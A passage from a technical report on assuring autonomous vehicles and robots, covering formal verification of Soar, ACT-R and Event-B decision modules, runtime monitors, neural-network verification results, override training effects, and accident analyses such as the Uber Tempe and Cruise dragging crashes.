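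Translation errors can make the verification results wrong. Soar does not require programmers to declare whether a variable holds a whole number or a decimal, and the translator sometimes assigned the wrong type. One such mistake made the checker report that false properties were true. Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed because the checker proved some properties suspiciously quickly. Engineers can test for such errors by including a few properties they know to be false.

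Requirements can also change when they are formalized for the model checker. The original requirement allowed the copilot to change position sensors only if the pilot agreed that the current one was faulty and another reliable sensor was available. The verified property covered the fault and the pilot's agreement but not the reliability of the replacement, so the Soar agent passed even though it did not check the replacement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found the omission when they compared the two versions of the requirement.

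They also had to restrict what the aircraft could do in the model, because the checker otherwise produced counterexamples in which the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle, or a faulty sensor recovered before the copilot had diagnosed it. Engineers can reasonably exclude the first case. But a real sensor with a loose connection could fail and recover this way, so excluding the second leaves a plausible fault unchecked.

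The proof about the human-machine team also assumes that the pilot responds to every sensor alert. A display can block a command that is not allowed, but it cannot ensure that a busy pilot responds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left missed and late responses to future work.

### ACT-R agents

ACT-R models human thought, including how long each step takes, so researchers have translated it into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski describe a translation scheme and use it to search models for defects automatically. The translation was manual, according to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, and targeted Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata.

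Much of this work aims to make psychological experiments reliable, but the same defects would matter in a machine. *But does it really do that?* considers three: situations in which no rule applies, rules that create unwanted knowledge, and badly chosen settings for the architecture. If no rule applies in a decision module, the module could do nothing while the car approaches a wall.

If the translation of ACT-R into timed automata is wrong, every result that depends on it is unreliable. *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R* therefore defines mathematically how the architecture behaves and uses that definition to prove that the timed-automaton version is correct. This proof is stronger evidence than testing the translation on examples.

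General tools for verifying Soar and ACT-R models are at an early stage. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) built three small tasks in both architectures, including a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. They translated the models by hand for nuXmv, the checker that Bhattacharyya and colleagues had used, but did not run the automated verification. They also left out ACT-R's random memory retrieval and Soar's main way of learning new rules. They found the manual work tedious and error-prone, and plan to build a compiler.

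A language such as Gwendolen is currently the easier choice for a new decision module, because its checker runs the agent program without translating it first. Soar or ACT-R makes more sense if the agent is already written in one of them or needs their forms of memory.

### When the agent learns

A proof about a fixed set of rules may stop applying once the agent learns something. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes how both architectures create rules while they run. Soar combines the rules that solved a subproblem into a new rule, which it can use after learning it once. ACT-R combines pairs of rules that fire in succession, and must learn the same combination several times before using it. Both can also change the values that determine which rule they select when several apply.

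Suppose a stop rule and a detour rule both apply when a robot is close to a wall, and the proof relies on the stop rule having the higher value. If several detours go well, learning may raise the detour rule's value above the stop rule's. The proof then no longer applies, even though no engineer has edited the program. In a talk on *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya pointed out that the usual ways of designing adaptive agents cannot diagnose such conflicts between rules, either before use or after the agent has adapted.

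*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) proposes checking an agent again after every change. Each agent's plan is a finite state machine. If a change breaks a required property, the agent has to choose a different change or repair the plan.

Rechecking the whole plan after each change could take too long in an emergency, so Gordon looked for changes that need little or no checking. Removing an option from a plan can never make a forbidden state reachable, so a rule such as "never enter the reactor hall" still holds. Adding an option can break that rule, and removing one can break a rule such as "eventually return to base" if it was the only way back. For changes without a general guarantee, Gordon developed algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan. One ran up to half a billion times faster than checking from scratch.

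Rechecking a plan after each change works for explicit plans that change in small steps, and the agent must keep using the old plan until the check finishes. A retrained neural network has no such plan to recheck. For a decision module, it is simpler to switch learning off before verification and keep it off. The cognitive component can keep learning, because the guarantee does not depend on how that component chooses its commands.

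### Adding detail in proved steps

Kobayashi and colleagues used a different method, refinement, for their self-driving car that pulls over. In refinement, engineers start with a model that describes only what the system must achieve. They then add detail in stages and prove at each stage that the new version does nothing the previous one forbids. The modelling language Event-B is built around refinement, and its software, Rodin, lists the statements engineers have to prove.

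For the final stop at the roadside, Kobayashi and colleagues built three models:

- The most abstract one treats the controllers and the decision module as a single unit. In each cycle, the car moves to some position and speed from which it can still brake before its target.
- The next one separates the unverified controller, the fallback and the decision module. It has four kinds of event, depending on which controller is in charge now and which will be in charge next.
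- The most detailed one adds the fallback's manoeuvre, in which the car holds its speed for a calculated time and then brakes.

The two-cycle switching rule came from a proof about the intermediate model. Kobayashi and colleagues required that, whenever the unverified controller is in charge, the car can still stop at its target after one more cycle of full acceleration. They had to prove that this would remain true after the controller had used that cycle, so the car needed enough room for two such cycles.

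Kobayashi and colleagues applied the same three stages to the lane change before the stop, where the car must also keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. They reused the strategy but wrote new models, because each manoeuvre involves different vehicles and conditions. They also had to complete every proof by hand, because Rodin's automatic provers handled the models' real numbers poorly. This work would grow with every manoeuvre a car has to perform.

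The Event-B proof covers the car's position and speed, so it bears more directly on collisions than a proof about an agent's beliefs. But it applies only to a model, whereas Benjumea and colleagues tested a robot. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest refining their models further into software. That refinement would have to account for rounding, since the models use exact numbers and a processor does not.

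The unverified controller may do anything that the most abstract model allows, but that model allows only speeds within the legal limit. The proof therefore depends on the easily overlooked assumption that a neural network in this role will never speed. In a real car, a separate limiter would have to enforce this, and engineers would have to verify the limiter too.

### Catching false assumptions during operation

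Engineers often have to simplify the modelled environment before a model checker can finish, because each added yes-or-no condition can double the number of situations to explore. Ten conditions give up to 1,024 combinations at each step. In *Energy Efficient Path Planning and Model Checking*, Niu (2017) modelled a mission with two unmanned vessels, a drone, a ground station and a radio network. The model included lost communications, collision risks, faults and energy levels, and Niu used the results to improve the vessels' decision logic.

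Engineers can reduce this number by ruling out combinations that they believe will never occur. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to detect when such a belief is wrong. Engineers write their assumptions in a simple language, and software uses that text to produce both the environment for the model checker and a monitor that compares the assumptions with events during operation. The monitor therefore checks the same assumptions that the proof used. Checking a running system against a formal specification in this way is called runtime verification.

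Ferrando and colleagues used AJPF to check a BDI agent for cruise control under two assumptions: the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. They checked that a car that was once safe will always eventually be safe again or be braking, according to the agent's beliefs. The assumptions reduced the check from 7,378 states and about 12 minutes to 2,947 states and about four and a half minutes. For a simulated Mars rover, the checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them.

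Ferrando and colleagues then changed the cruise control so that it could no longer overrule the driver. This made the property false in general, because a driver who kept accelerating in an unsafe situation would prevent the car from ever braking. The checker still reported that the property held under the assumption that drivers never do this. In a driving simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor reported the broken assumption when the unsafe acceleration occurred, and took about half a millisecond on average to process an event.

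The monitor did not prevent the crash, because nothing acted on its report. It may also report a fault late. In the rover test, Ferrando and colleagues made the camera mast fail to open after a command. The monitor detected the fault only when the rover began its next action without confirmation that the mast was open. A time limit on the confirmation would catch the fault sooner.

The monitor also relies on the agent's beliefs. If the perception software wrongly reports that the road is safe, the monitor receives the same report and detects no problem. It can detect events that contradict the assumptions, but not errors that look like normal driving.

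Assumptions can also fail during normal operation. The cruise control can accelerate by itself, so the car could reach the speed limit without the driver touching the pedal. The monitor would then report that the assumption had been violated. If this happened often, engineers would need to correct the assumption and run the model check again.

In a Simplex architecture, a broken assumption in the decision module's proof could be another reason to switch to the fallback. Switching helps only if the fallback's safety does not rest on the same assumption. If the proof assumes a dry road and the wheels start to slip, a fallback that needs dry-road braking is no longer safe either. The car would need a second fallback verified for wet roads.

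## Testing the cognitive component and the whole system

A verified decision module does not remove the need to test the cognitive component. Suppose the neural network driving a delivery van needs rescuing d times an hour from hazards that the module can detect, and each rescue fails with probability p. Suppose the network also causes b dangerous events an hour that the module cannot detect, such as driving at a pedestrian whom no sensor picked up. The rate of unprevented dangerous events is then about

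dp + b

per hour. With one rescue every 10 hours and one failed rescue in 10,000, the first term is 10⁻⁵. If undetectable events happen once in 1,000 hours, b is 10⁻³, which is a hundred times larger. Improving the decision module would then make almost no difference.

Testers can estimate d from ordinary driving by replaying each intervention in a simulator with the override off, which separates necessary interventions from false ones. Five necessary interventions in 100 hours give an estimate of 0.05 an hour, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.105, assuming they occur at random. Testers need separate estimates for wet roads, darkness and heavy traffic. Measuring b is harder because the module logs nothing when it misses a hazard. Testers have to compare recorded drives with an independent reference, such as human labels or a better sensor fitted only for the tests.

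### Proving properties of a neural network

Verifying a neural network means proving that every input in a stated range produces an acceptable output. Many of these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a toy network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so a tool that bounds the terms separately gets an upper limit of 2 and the proof fails. If the tool splits the range at zero, one term is always zero in each half, so the limit falls to 1 and the proof succeeds. This method is called branch and bound. In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the number of cases.

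The standard early test used 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. When Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017, checking one property on one network took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure means that some input breaks the property, which may or may not lead to a collision.

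*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The annual competition has since grown to 13 tools and 30 sets. In 2026 the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives that tool's results on some of those problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved in 2026 |
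|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about advisories | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft-taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output stays close to a linear formula | 60 of 60 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |
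| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small changes in pixel values | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its type as well as its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but the winner solved a larger share of the VGG-16 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is hard to trust because the winner's team, which supplied those problems, had removed any with known counterexamples, and because ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The competition included no language or vision-language planners, which can have billions of parameters.

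Most of the image proofs also cover few of the conditions a vehicle will encounter. A proof that tiny pixel changes cannot alter the label of one photograph of a road sign does not cover the same sign in fog. The taxiing problems address this by joining the controller to a second network that generates camera images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings. The property held in 59 of the 60 cases. Those proofs cover every image the generator can produce in the stated ranges, but not conditions it never produces, such as glare or snow.

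Verification is more directly useful for small networks that do not process images. One set of 12 problems concerned learned functions of two to six variables that mark out a safe set for a controlled machine. Three tools settled all 12, proving six functions correct and finding errors in the other six. A function proved correct could define the recoverable set in a decision module, provided the model of the machine is accurate.

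Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The runner-up, which two researchers produced in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, made no such errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof with each such claim. Until then, assessors could ask for agreement between two independently written tools.

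### Statistical limits on perception error

For large perception networks, engineers usually have to settle for a statistical claim. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the error rate by weighting each possible error by how often its input arises in use. A test result therefore applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. For example, if a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in rain and 0.1% in dry weather, it misses 0.19% overall when a tenth of the pedestrians appear in rain. In a city where half of them do, the same detector misses 0.55%.

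Conformal prediction, which supplied the error limit in the interface contract, similarly requires the calibration images and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive video frames violate this condition badly. A thousand frames at ten a second cover only 100 seconds of one drive, so they might all show the same street in the same light.

Engineers can instead calibrate on 999 whole drives, using the largest position error in each. The 95% chance then applies to the whole next drive, if that drive is exchangeable with the others. For a 99.9% chance, they would have to use the largest of the 999 values, and a higher level would require more drives.

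The 95% is also an average. A detector that stays within its limit for 99% of daytime images and 59% of night images reaches 95% overall if nine images in ten are from daytime. A vehicle that works at night needs a separate limit, calibrated on night drives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cites recent work on limits that vary with the state of the system and proposes including such limits in interface specifications.

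A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can warn when new images no longer resemble the calibration set. One common design measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Engineers can set the alarm threshold so that familiar images rarely exceed it, but they cannot calculate how many unfamiliar images it will catch, because that depends on which ones the system encounters. The monitor works only if an unfamiliar scene has unfamiliar features. A network that has learned to ignore texture might give a wet road and a sheet of ice almost the same features. Testers can leave a whole condition, such as snow, out of the training data and measure how often the monitor reports it, but a good result for snow does not show that the monitor will detect smoke.

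At ten images a second, a threshold that only 1% of familiar images exceed would raise an alarm every ten seconds on average. The vehicle would be unusable if each alarm triggered the fallback, so these alarms are better handled by the staged response to rising uncertainty described earlier.

### Controllers that come to depend on the override

Training a controller with an override can make it need more interventions later, because it may never learn to avoid danger if the override always does this for it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents by reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. They tested each trained agent 100 times with the override on and off.

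In the docking tasks, the override enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target and was about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. Within 20 metres, any speed above 0.2 m/s counted as a crash. Some agents received a small penalty whenever the override acted. The table gives the share of successful runs for one learning algorithm and one form of override, a Simplex switch that simulates the path the fallback would take.

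| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence is therefore a risk but not inevitable. It varied even between agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The penalty reduced dependence in two-dimensional docking but did not eliminate it. Of the four override designs in the study, a Simplex switch with a precomputed safe set produced the least dependence. Hamilton and colleagues think switches did better than filters because a switch acts only at the last moment, so the agent explores more for itself.

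Hamilton and colleagues found that the most reliable method across their study was to train without an override and penalise violations of the safety limits. This is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and engineers can add the override after training. For training on a real machine, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using the override with a penalty.

A dependent controller may appear to perform very well in normal operation because the override is always on. But it makes more demands on the fallback, which increases d, and it may act unsafely when a sensor fault stops the module from detecting a danger. Testers should therefore run each new version of the network in simulation with the override disconnected. A large drop in success would be a reason to retrain the network, even if the system passes every test with the override connected.

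### Testing across the interface

Good test results for each part do not show that the parts work together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that model accuracy and neural coverage (the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate) provide little evidence about system safety. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a neuron, unlike a variable in ordinary software, has no clear meaning, so activating more neurons may not reveal more faults.

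Fault injection tests the connection directly. Testers corrupt one field of a message at a time while the rest of the system runs normally. The shuttle's pedestrian detector from the interface contract has eight fields, and each needs at least one fault with a stated pass condition:

| Field | Injected fault | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Give a person pushing a bicycle an unknown label | Module still treats the position as occupied |
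| Units | Send feet in the field for metres | Module finds the conflict with lidar and uses the nearer distance |
| Coordinate frame | Move the origin back 2 m | Same |
| Timestamp | Put a new time on an old image | Module detects that the scene has not changed as the shuttle moved |
| Uncertainty | Delete the value | Module rejects the message |
| Source | Send one camera's view under two names | Module counts it once |
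| Software version | Report an uncalibrated version | Module refuses to use the old error limits |
| Status | Cover the lens but report "clear" | Lidar check still stops the shuttle |

Four of these faults leave a message that looks valid, so the module will fail the test, no matter how good its code is, unless the shuttle gives it a second source of information.

Testers should also delay, drop, repeat and reorder messages. The shuttle takes a new image every 0.1 seconds. Its contract allows a message to arrive up to 0.15 seconds after its image and to expire 0.3 seconds after it. If one message arrives on time and the next is lost, the third can arrive 0.35 seconds after the first image, which is 0.05 seconds after the first message expires. A single lost message can therefore trigger a stop even when every clause in the contract holds. Extending the expiry time to 0.35 seconds would fix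 this, but at 10 m/s it would add about 0.65 metres to the required detection range, because the shuttle would travel another 50 centimetres and a running pedestrian another 15.

Ordinary driving rarely reaches the edge of the recoverable set, so testers have to force interventions there. For the car approaching a wall at 3 m/s, the two-cycle check fails when the wall is less than 3.07 metres away. Testers can start the car slightly beyond that distance, command full acceleration and measure where it stops, which should be about half a metre from the wall. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late while the car coasts at 3.4 m/s, it travels an extra 0.68 metres and hits the wall. The first runs should use a foam barrier. Testers then repeat them with worn brakes, a full load, a downhill slope and the largest sensor errors the proof covers.

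The return of control to the cognitive component needs separate tests because the component has not been driving the car. A planner may continue as if the car had carried out its last plan, and a network with memory may have stored commands that never reached the motors. Testers should return control while the original fault is still present, while messages are being lost, and after both short and long interventions. They should check that the first command after the return goes through the decision module and count how often control switches back and forth.

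Engineers can also use the results of these tests to set the module's thresholds, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes. They then need new tests for the final evidence, because thresholds fitted to one set of runs will perform better on those runs than on new ones.

### The cost of false interventions

The learned veto in the earlier example runs ten checks a second and falsely fails one in a million, which produces 0.036 false interventions an hour, or one every 28 hours. For a single test vehicle this is a nuisance. A fleet of 1,000 vans that each drive ten hours a day would have 360 false interventions a day. If one in 1,000 of these sudden stops led to a rear-end collision, the fleet would have such a collision about every three days. To limit each van to one false intervention in 10,000 hours, the error rate per check would have to fall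 below about three in a billion.

Requiring two failed checks in a row reduces false interventions far less than it would if errors were independent, because glare or a dirty lens usually affects many images in succession. If half of all false failures persist into the next check, the rule only about halves false interventions. It also delays each real intervention by 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres.

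Suppose a module predicts how much room a van will have as it passes a parked car, and brakes if the prediction is below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the module less likely to miss a necessary stop but more likely to brake unnecessarily. The prediction error is normally distributed. The table compares a path that would just touch the car with one that would clear it safely by 1.5 metres.

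| Threshold | Standard deviation of error | Missed hazard, per check | False intervention, per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 m | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 1 m | 0.25 m | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 0.75 m | 0.125 m | One in a billion | One in a billion |

In the first three rows, lowering the rate of one error raises the rate of the other. Only the better sensor in the last row reduces both. Engineers who can't improve the sensor can reduce false interventions by having the planner keep further from obstacles, but this reduces speed somewhat.

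### Evidence from aircraft

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is the best documented case of this trade-off in service. Its unverified controller is a human pilot, who can switch the system off, so frequent false interventions could have led pilots to stop using it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because the designers would not accept a system that interfered with normal flying. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision that had occurred before.

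To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the interval in which the system has to act. It starts when an automatic recovery would no longer be a nuisance and ends at the last moment when the recovery can still clear the ground.

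The developers measured the budget in seconds because height alone is a poor guide to how much time remains. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s descends 141 metres each second in a 45-degree dive, but only 17 in a 5-degree descent. A fixed height limit would either trigger constantly in low flight or act too late in a dive. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

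Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were representative and independent, the true failure rate would be below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reports that the final low-level test flight had no nuisance activations. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers later adjusted the trajectory predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers to widen the protection and further reduce nuisance activations. The trade-off between the two was therefore not fixed, since better predictions could improve both.

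By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had four reported saves. A later count in *Popular Science* credited it with saving 11 pilots. This is strong evidence that an override can wait until almost the last moment and still work. The evidence applies less well to city streets. The F-35 version, as the Air Force Research Laboratory describes it, uses satellite positioning and a stored terrain map, which would not show a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The recovery is also a simple roll and pull-up.

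Evidence for civil aircraft is more limited. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisances in 53 flights, totalling 61.3 hours, of a light aircraft with a similar system that worked through a commercial autopilot. Even zero nuisances in that time would establish only that they happen less than about once in 20 hours.

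Learned agents have flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, with safety pilots on board. DARPA, the US defence research agency behind the programme, reported 21 test flights up to September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots did not have to switch off the agents during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but estimating d requires a count of how often an automatic limit changed or stopped a manoeuvre, which this result does not provide.

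A 2020 demonstration by Cofer and colleagues matches the Simplex pattern more closely. They used several kinds of monitor to provide runtime assurance for a neural network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. The system kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. This supports the design for defects that the monitors can detect, but estimating b would require trials with faults that the designers did not anticipate.

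## Recognising how these systems fail

Engineers investigating an accident can start by taking four timestamps from the logs: when a sensor first detected the hazard, when the software recognised it as a hazard, when a protective command reached the actuators, and when the machine became safe. A long gap between detection and recognition points to perception or prediction. A gap between recognition and the command points to the decision module or the messages to and from it. If the machine did further harm after the command, the fallback needs examining.

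### An intervention held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the log in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

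| Seconds before impact | What the software inferred | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not on the car's path | The car kept its speed |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | The car kept its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | The car kept its speed |
| 2.6 | A stationary bicycle, not on the car's path | The car kept its speed |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer round it |
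| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | The software started a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Collision still imminent | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her. Without those positions, it often treated her as stationary, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

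Uber designed its software to withhold braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

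After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently. But an emergency already required more braking than the software allowed, so hard braking could prevent the collision only if the hazard had eased during the delay.

Removing the delay alone would not have saved the woman. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was 22 metres from her when the delay began. If it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 15.5 m/s instead of 17.4 m/s, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. Under the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s.

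The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 4.5 m/s in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit, but it supports keeping a second braking system active.

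The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. Uber's design depended on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Uber later removed the delay, moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s). False alarms remain a concern at higher speeds. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* covers robotaxis that could brake unexpectedly and raise the risk of a rear-end collision.

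Testers can find this kind of failure by putting a sudden obstacle in front of the car and measuring the time between recognition and braking. The software should also log every protective command it suppresses. If confirming an alarm takes time, the car can brake moderately in the meantime. One second of braking at 3 m/s² would reduce the speed by 3 m/s, and would cause a mild jolt if the alarm were false.

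### A fallback that adds to the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineering consultants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible. Parts of the engineering report are redacted.

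The car's tracking software dropped the pedestrian 2 seconds before impact and then identified her only intermittently. It did detect something in the road ahead, and sent a braking command a quarter of a second before impact. The engineering consultants calculated that braking when she entered the lane, about half a second earlier, would have avoided hitting her.

After the impact, the software had to choose between staying still and pulling over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that this choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software inferred a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian and the left front wheel had run over her. It therefore chose to pull over.

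The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and moved off again a twentieth of a second later. It reached 3.4 m/s with the pedestrian underneath. It stopped again only because her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's ability to move. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

The manoeuvre was pointless as well as harmful, and it involved a second error. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the consultants' finding that the car had mistaken its location and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

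Staying still would have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact, and given people time to intervene. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. When emergency responders arrived, they asked the staff to keep the car where it was. Waiting would have blocked a lane, and Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

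Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault. It updated the software so that the car would have remained stationary in the same situation. Cruise described the defect as affecting pedestrians low on the ground, but Koopman found that the pedestrian in this collision was at least partly on the bonnet at first, so a fix that covered only people lying in the road would be too narrow.

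A safer rule is to stay still after any unexplained contact and to move only with positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car. If the software loses track of a person a few metres away, it should assume they are still nearby. Warning signs in the logs include a track that ends close to the car and a wheel that turns much faster than the car is moving, as the robotaxi's left front wheel did when it spun at perhaps 9 m/s.

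### Two programs that disagree about the machine

An interface can fail even when the software on each side follows its specification. Suppose one program stops sending messages to signal that a boat should stop, but the program receiving them treats silence as an instruction to continue. The boat would keep moving, even though both programs could pass their separate tests.

Two US Navy accidents in 2025 may belong in this category. In the first, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a Californian harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying the vessel had received an "inadvertent command"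 to start its engine. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

In July, an uncrewed boat stalled during another test off California, and a second uncrewed boat ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software problem. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) describes footage in which the second boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave and rides over the other's foredeck.

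Reuters, in a report Dawn published in August 2025, blamed both accidents on faulty software together with mistakes by people. One of the problems it listed was that the boats' onboard systems and the separately supplied autonomy software had failed to communicate properly. Its source for this explanation was one anonymous person with direct knowledge. The Navy and the boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment.

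The Navy's statement and the video are good evidence of what the boats did, but the anonymous account is weaker evidence of why they did it. It does not specify which message failed, whether software lost or misread it, or how much each cause contributed to each accident. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, but the pause does not establish that this software caused either accident.

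Designers can protect against both outcomes without knowing the exact cause. A vessel under tow could have a physical switch that prevents its engine from starting, whatever command arrives. A moving boat's decision module could use the boat's own radar to avoid a stalled boat without relying on a message from it.

Logs from both sides of the interface are the best place to look for a mismatch. Engineers should match each command with the receiver's acknowledgement and the resulting change in the machine. If the autonomy software records a boat as "under tow, engine off" while the engine controller records it as "ready", the two records already conflict, even if nothing has moved. Tests should include mode changes, restarts and lost connections, because either program may reset its record of the boat's state without notifying the other.

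### A safe stop multiplied across a fleet

Stopping can be safe for one car but dangerous when hundreds do it at once, because they can block junctions, fire engines and one another. Testing cars one at a time will not reveal this danger.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also produced a surge of these requests, and some cars waited at junctions for answers. Fortune (2025) describes some that stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing other drivers to swerve round them.

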